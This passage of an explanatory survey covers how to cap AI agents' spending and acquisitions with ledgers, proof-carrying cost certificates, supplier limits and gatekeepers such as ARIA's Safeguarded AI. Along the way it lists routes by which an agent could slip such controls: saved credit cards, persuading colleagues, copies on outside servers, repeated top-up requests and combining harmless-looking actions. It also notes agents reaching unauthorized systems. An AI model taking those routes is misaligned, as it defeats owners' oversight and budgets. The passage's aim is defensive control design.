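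Zhang warns that these counts do not measure money. The system treats a call and its automatic retries as one logical call, so the supplier may bill for more requests than the system counted. The evaluation includes crash recovery and 33 safety tasks, in which the full system allowed no unauthorized actions. But the safety tasks test permissions, not spending limits, and the experiments with real models report tokens rather than dollars.

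An example from *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why the cautious third row of the table is necessary. In this version, with dollar amounts added for illustration, a parent agent divides $100 equally between workers A and B. B spends its $50. A sends a $50 payment, but the reply gets lost. The parent eventually assumes that A has failed, takes back the $50 and gives it to B, which spends it. Then A's payment goes through, bringing total spending to $150 on a $100 budget.

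A longer wait does not solve this, because a payment that never happened looks the same to the parent as one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until the payment service confirms the payment, or certifies that it did not happen and that the service will reject the request if it arrives later. If neither is possible, the system can write the money off, but it cannot spend it again. Their accounting rule is

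available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

where "uncertain" covers requests that the system has sent but not yet settled. A unique number on each request, which many payment services accept, is not enough. It stops the service from carrying out one request twice, but A's payment and B's second payment are different requests that draw on the same $50.

Zhu and Wang prove that spending under their method stays within the original budget if every payment passes through a trusted gateway that never charges more than the reserved maximum. They also prove that workers who have lost contact with each other can safely spend only money that was set aside for each of them beforehand. They tested the design by exhaustively checking small cases and by running two processes with deliberate crashes, but have not tested it with commercial language models or in everyday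 use.

### Limits set by suppliers and platforms

An agent's owner can also set limits outside the agent's software. According to Khan, OpenAI lets a program set a maximum output length for each call, and both OpenAI and Anthropic offer spending limits for an organization or a workspace. Amazon's cloud service can cut off access to its models when spending reaches a threshold. Faulty or malicious code in the agent cannot bypass these limits, so within their scope they are stronger than limits enforced by any library.

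Suppliers' spending limits are often too broad. If twenty agents share an account with a monthly limit of $1,000, one of them can use up the whole amount and stop the other nineteen. A limit at one supplier also doesn't cover what an agent spends at another. A maximum output length applies only to a single call and does not limit the number of calls. Khan therefore recommends setting a separate budget for each agent within the supplier's overall limit.

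Software between the agent and the supplier can fill part of this gap. LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many suppliers, can keep a budget for each user, though in Khan's test it checked the cost only after each call. The payment service ATXP gives each agent a wallet and rejects requests once the wallet is empty, but it cannot stop a request already under way. Ye and Tan compared eight widely used agent frameworks and found that all could limit rounds and running time, but none had a built-in cost budget.

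### Bounds calculated before the run

Khan searched publications from 2023 to 2026 and found no earlier work that applied affine or capability types to the dollar cost of model calls. Static cost analysis has less information to use for model calls than for blockchain programs, where each instruction uses a known amount of gas.

A static bound is still possible for a workflow with a fixed shape. Suppose a program makes at most six model calls, as the coding agents did under their contract, and each call uses at most 8,000 tokens, including its prompt. The workflow then uses at most 6 × 8,000 = 48,000 tokens, and a checker can accept it for a budget of 50,000 before it starts. The program has to limit the prompts as well as the outputs, because each new prompt may include the text of all the earlier rounds.

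Dall'Olio's certificates, whose checker has a soundness proof in Lean, could in principle record such a calculation, with each call assumed to use 8,000 tokens. If a call uses more than that because of hidden reasoning tokens, the checker still accepts the certificate, but the bill can exceed the bound.

Khan used several verification tools, including Verus, which checks Rust programs, to confirm that the budget's rules are consistent. No outside expert has reviewed the Verus proofs. The claim that the compiled program follows the same rules as its source code is still a conjecture, and Khan estimates that proving it would take one person about 12 months.

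## Bounding a sequence of certified AI actions

Even when nobody can check an agent's whole sequence of actions in advance, each action can be a short program with a proven cost bound, and a ledger can limit the sum of these bounds. None of the agent systems described above combines all the necessary parts, but they fit together as follows:

1. The agent submits a program, along with a certificate for the claim that it costs at most b dollars.
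2. A small checker verifies the certificate against the program and a list of prices.
3. The ledger compares b with the money available. If there is enough, it reserves b dollars. Otherwise, it refuses the program.
4. The program runs through a restricted interface, which offers only the operations on the price list.
5. The ledger charges the actual cost and makes the rest of the reservation available again. If nobody can establish the actual cost, it charges b.

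Adaptive Fuzz uses much the same arrangement for privacy budgets.

Suppose the agent submits a program that looks up at most four suppliers at $1 each and may then place one order for at most $6. The certificate uses the number of remaining suppliers as a ranking function, and the checker calculates a bound of 4 × $1 + $6 = $10. If the program looks up two suppliers and places no order, it costs $2, and the ledger returns the other $8.

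### Proof-carrying code

The first two steps come from proof-carrying code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied this technique to an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls a computer. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants the kernel to run their code attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) worked out the method in more detail. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, while the recipient only runs a simple checker. The recipient has to trust the checker and the policy, but not the supplier.

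The recipient also computes, from the code, the statement that the proof must establish, so a supplier cannot attach a valid proof of some easier statement. If somebody changes the code or the proof in transit, the check normally fails, and if it still succeeds, the changed code is safe too. For the same reason, the recipient is protected whether an agent submits a wrong certificate through carelessness or hostility.

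In Necula's method, the recipient checks a program once and can then run it any number of times, because running safe code does not make it less safe. But each run can use up part of a budget. Although the $10 certificate remains valid for every run, eleven runs could cost $110, so each run needs its own reservation.

A program can also hold a reservation without spending it. Dall'Olio proves that a program with an accepted cost bound cannot run forever if every loop test and every call costs something. Dollar prices do not meet this condition, because some operations are free and a loop of them can run forever. Ten such programs, each with a $10 reservation, would tie up a $100 budget without spending any of it. The certificate should therefore also limit the number of steps, or the interface should impose a time limit.

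### Why the total stays within the budget

Let B be the initial budget. The ledger records three amounts: A is the money available, Q is the money reserved for running programs, and C is the total charged for finished ones. Let S be the amount that the agent has actually spent so far. The claim is that these statements always hold:

A + Q + C = B,  A ≥ 0,  S ≤ Q + C

At the start, A = B and the other amounts are zero, so all three are true. Only four things can happen next:

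- The ledger reserves b dollars, which it does only if b ≤ A. A falls by b and Q rises by b, so their sum stays the same and A does not drop below zero.
- A running program spends money. S rises, but the program's own spending never exceeds its reservation, which Q includes.
- The ledger settles a finished program by charging c dollars, where c is at least the actual cost and at most b. Q falls by b, C rises by c, and A rises by b − c.
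- The ledger refuses a program, and nothing changes.

Each running program has spent at most its reservation, and each finished program at most its charge, so S ≤ Q + C after every step. By induction, the three statements hold after any number of steps. Since Q + C = B − A ≤ B, total spending S never exceeds the initial budget B. This bound holds however many actions the agent takes and however it chooses them.

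Apart from the correctness of the checker and the ledger, the proof relies on six assumptions:

- Complete mediation: every payment passes through the interface.
- Bounded prices: no operation costs more than its listed price.
- Final settlement: a finished program causes no further charges.
- A single ledger: all sessions and copies of the agent draw on the same A, and the ledger handles one request at a time.
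- No hidden top-ups: nothing except reservations and settlements changes A.
- Additivity: the total is the sum of what the separate actions cost.

If a certificate can fail with some small probability, the ledger can include a second account for error credits, as long as each probability bound holds after every possible history.

### The value of refunds

Suppose an agent has $100, and every action reserves $10 but costs $2. The next table compares a ledger that keeps the whole reservation with one that returns the unused part.

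| Actions completed | Available without refunds | Available with refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $90 | $98 |
| 10 | $0 | $80 |
| 45 | – | $10 |
| 46 | – | $8 |

Without refunds, the agent stops after 10 actions, having spent $20. With refunds, it can start the 46th action because exactly $10 remains. After that action, it stops with $92 spent and $8 left. That would pay for four more actions, but starting one requires reserving $10.

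If each action reserves b and costs k, a budget of B with refunds allows (B − b)/k + 1 actions, rounded down. With refunds, a more precise certificate makes little difference. For a $100 budget and actions that cost $2 each, lowering the reservation from $10 to $3 raises the number of actions from 46 to 49. Without refunds, the same change raises it from 10 to 33.

Running actions in parallel does not change the total number completed in this example. The agent can start ten at once, then eight with the $80 that remains, then six, and so on, again completing 46 actions, in 13 rounds. Unclear outcomes reduce the total. If the cost of the first five actions cannot be determined, the ledger charges $50 for them, and the remaining $50 allows only 21 more.

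### Payments outside the interface

If the agent controls a web browser in which its owner has saved a credit card, it can make a purchase that never reaches the ledger. Odersky and colleagues call the property that rules this out capability completeness. It requires capabilities to control every effect that matters for safety, except those the system can contain while the code runs. Zhang likewise excludes software that bypasses the runtime from the guarantees of Agent libOS. In 2026, AI agents reached systems outside the scope their operators had authorized, so complete mediation needs testing.

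A prepaid account that holds $100, like the wallets mentioned earlier, adds a second limit on spending if the owner keeps all other payment details away from the agent. It does not limit debts or the spending of other people's money. If the agent persuades a colleague to order $500 of equipment, the interface records one email and the account balance does not change.

### Prices, copies and top-ups

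A certificate depends on the prices it assumes. For purchases, the interface can attach a maximum price to each order, so the supplier rejects the order instead of charging more.

Suppose the cap is $100 and each action costs $15, but the ledger reserves only $10 for it. If the agent takes one action at a time and the ledger charges the true cost after each, the agent can take seven actions and spend $105. Each excess reduces what remains for later actions, so only the last one can push the total over the cap. If the agent starts ten actions at once, the ledger can't record any excess until all ten have started, and the total is $150.

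Some charges arrive after settlement. A subscription at $10 a month has cost $10 when the program finishes and $120 after a year. The ledger should reserve the full commitment, or the interface should not offer subscriptions. Other consequences have no maximum cost. Sending a message might cost a fraction of a cent, but a false accusation in it could expose the owner to a claim for damages far larger than the budget.

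A cap also fails if the agent gets a new ledger too often. Five sessions with $100 each can spend $500, and a $100 limit that resets daily allows $36,500 a year. Restoring a saved copy of an agent causes the same problem if it also restores the old balance. In Zhang's system, a copy made from a saved state must reserve its budget from its current parent, and it does not regain permissions that were revoked after the save. These rules cover only copies that the runtime creates, not a copy on a rented server that pays from another account.

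Top-ups do not invalidate the proof if the ledger records them. If the owner adds U dollars in total, the same argument gives S ≤ B + U, which caps spending only if U is also capped. An account that automatically adds $100 whenever the balance falls below $10 has no effective cap. An agent that has no operation for adding money can still ask for more, and a person who approves twenty separate requests for $50 adds $1,000, perhaps without ever seeing that total. One remedy is to give top-ups their own limit, which the person who approves them cannot raise.

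### When harms do not add

Owners also care about harm, and the same ledger could in principle hold a harm budget. The proof would then need the harm of a sequence to be at most the sum of the harms of its actions. This can fail. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators. Switching off either one alone may do no harm, but switching off both could cause $1 million of damage in a power cut. A checker that assesses each action separately would deduct nothing from the harm budget for either. Access rights cause similar difficulties, and Zhang's threat model includes agents that combine several plausible actions into a dangerous one.

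The ledger could instead charge each action for the harm it adds, given everything that has already happened. The charge would be $0 for the first shutdown and $1 million for the second. These charges always add up to the harm of the whole sequence, because each one is the difference between the total harm before and after the action. But the checker would then need the complete history, including what other agents and people have done, and a way to predict how those actions interact.

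### Spending and acquisition

The proof limits what the agent spends but not what it gains. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and each $10 purchase lets it earn $12. If the interface adds the earnings to the available money, the agent never runs out. After 50 purchases, it has spent $500 and has $200 left. If the earnings go to an account that the agent cannot draw on, it stops after ten purchases, having spent $100 and earned its owner $120.

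Refunds from shops need similar care. If an agent buys a $40 item and returns it, crediting the $40 lets it repeat this indefinitely. Its net spending stays within $100, but the total value of its purchases has no limit.

An agent can gain many things without making a payment, for example by opening a free account, accepting an invitation to a shared folder or winning somebody's trust. A spending ledger would not block these gains, so an owner who wants to limit them needs a separate cap on what the agent acquires.

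Types can help when trusted code creates the thing that the agent gains, because that code can require a permit first. This is minting under a quota. In the notation used earlier for call tokens, the operation could have the type

acquire : Permits (n + 1) ⊸ Request → Capability ⊗ Permits n

An agent that starts with three permits can acquire at most three capabilities. If trusted code returns a permit whenever the agent gives up a capability, the limit applies to the number held at one time. The agent must not be able to use a capability after giving it up, so the capability should also be linear.

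| Gain | Can trusted code require a permit? | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| earnings paid into the agent's own account | yes | payments into other accounts |
| permissions in the owner's systems | yes | information kept after a permission ends |
| sub-agents started through the runtime | yes | copies running elsewhere |
| accounts with outside services | for the sign-up only | powers that the service adds later |
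| influence over people | no | almost all of it |

Agent libOS comes close to this for permissions. An agent can load new skills, write new tools and start child processes, but Zhang's rules do not let any of these steps expand its authority over existing resources. Expanding that authority requires an explicit grant from the host, the trusted software that runs the agent. However, a process that creates a new object may receive access to it automatically. If the number of new objects matters, creating one should require a permit too.

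Influence is the hardest gain to limit because no software module creates a person's trust. Limiting messages is a poor substitute because their number doesn't determine how much influence the agent gains. A single message may persuade an administrator to grant access to a database. Granting access can require a permit, so the quota still limits this use of influence, but the quota has no effect if the administrator instead copies the database and sends it to the agent.

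### Guaranteed safe AI

To charge correctly for the second generator, a checker needs a model of the hospital. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using such models to make AI safe in general. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
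- A verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The $100 procedure is a very small example, with the price list as its world model and the budget as its specification. A larger specification could deal directly with totals. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could limit the number of accidents of a given severity per year, which would cover harm from combinations of actions as well as from single ones.

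They argue that testing alone cannot give such guarantees, because it assumes that future conditions resemble the tests. A self-driving car may complete a million test miles safely, but other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars after getting used to them. The problem is worse over a long sequence of actions, since the agent's own actions can change the conditions.

Their definition requires the world model to include every possible future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should overestimate these effects. They acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalize, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data.

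Other researchers choose narrower goals. Odersky and colleagues say that precise specifications of an agent's behavior are often unavailable or impractical, and offer types as a compromise. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) does not try to verify that an AI system's output is correct about the outside world, because that would require formalizing the world. In Koomullil's design, the language model only proposes actions, and a small runtime permits an action if it meets formally stated conditions.

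A pilot of this design shows how a sound checker can still miss dangerous actions. In a controlled file system, the design blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, short of its 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked none of the harmless actions that involved deleting or changing files. According to Koomullil, the conditions that needed extending could be identified from the log of missed attacks. The misses thus came from the specification, and a more reliable proof checker would not have prevented them. The test was small and came from the designer's own company, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the design would perform in other settings.

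Dalrymple and colleagues argue persuasively that a guarantee needs only a cautious estimate, not an exact specification. If a program uses an operation that the model does not cover, the checker can reject it. This blocks some useful work, much as reserving $10 for a $2 action does. But rejecting unknown operations does not protect against unknown consequences of familiar ones, such as sending an email. A model can overestimate an email's effects on the recipient only if it includes those effects in some form.

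The approach is therefore most convincing where a system affects its surroundings through a few well-understood channels. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) cites seL4, a small operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, as evidence that the approach can work in such cases. Systems built with such verified components, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers in a US military research program.

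### The Safeguarded AI program

Ammann's paper is the revised plan for a £59 million program that Dalrymple originally led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers", systems that verify what the AI does.

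In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains the first major change to the program. General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw less value in paying a team to develop specialized ones. ARIA canceled that part of the program and moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned first to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

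ARIA's stated reasons for these decisions are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of better cybersecurity, and Ammann still plans to extend the work to physical systems, so the decisions do not show that real-world effects are impossible to specify. But they postpone the most relevant test, a guarantee for a system whose actions affect people and machines in complicated ways. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as the first demonstration. A firewall controls traffic between computers, so its effects are much narrower.

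One of ARIA's reasons is that the original plan allowed for the possibility that high-risk AI might not become openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now considers falsified. A gatekeeper limits only the agents behind it, so if anyone can run an equally capable model without one, even a perfect cap on every supervised agent does not limit the total harm from all agents.

### Is a runtime meter enough?

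An engineer might object that the cost certificate is unnecessary. The proof uses it only to show that a running program never spends more than its reservation. The interface could ensure this by tracking spending and refusing any operation that would take the total past $10. The agent could then submit any program, or choose one operation at a time without writing a program. Zhang's system uses no cost certificates. It reserves a maximum for each model call and rechecks the agent's authority just before a protected operation runs.

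For the spending cap, the objection is correct. Necula wanted to avoid run-time checks partly because they slow programs down, and his method produced network filters that were faster than comparable ones. Speed matters much less for an agent, since checking a balance takes far less time than calling a language model.

However, a meter can leave a job half finished, as with the twelve seat bookings at the start, whereas a checker rejects the program before any payment is made. A careful programmer could avoid half-finished jobs without a checker by reserving enough for the whole job, or by booking only what the program can cancel. This works for two or three payments but is harder when the number of payments depends on loops and earlier results.

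A meter is also limited to what it can observe. It can read a price from a receipt, but a program's output does not show how much privacy a query used up, how likely an action was to fail, or what harm will appear months later. In those cases, the ledger needs a figure from an analysis of the program.

Certificates may also become easier to obtain. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train models on tasks in which a trusted checker verifies the model's proofs. He argues that cheating would be much harder on these tasks than on ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. An agent that writes proofs well could attach a certificate bounding resource use to most of its programs with little extra effort.

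The two approaches can also work together. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare each run with the mathematical model, and the certified systems it describes may include a backup controller. For the agent with $100, the interface could meter every program and require certificates only for those that would do damage if stopped halfway. Someone would still have to check the price list, the interface and the rules for top-ups. Ammann expects this kind of checking to become more important, because as AI systems take over writing proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them.
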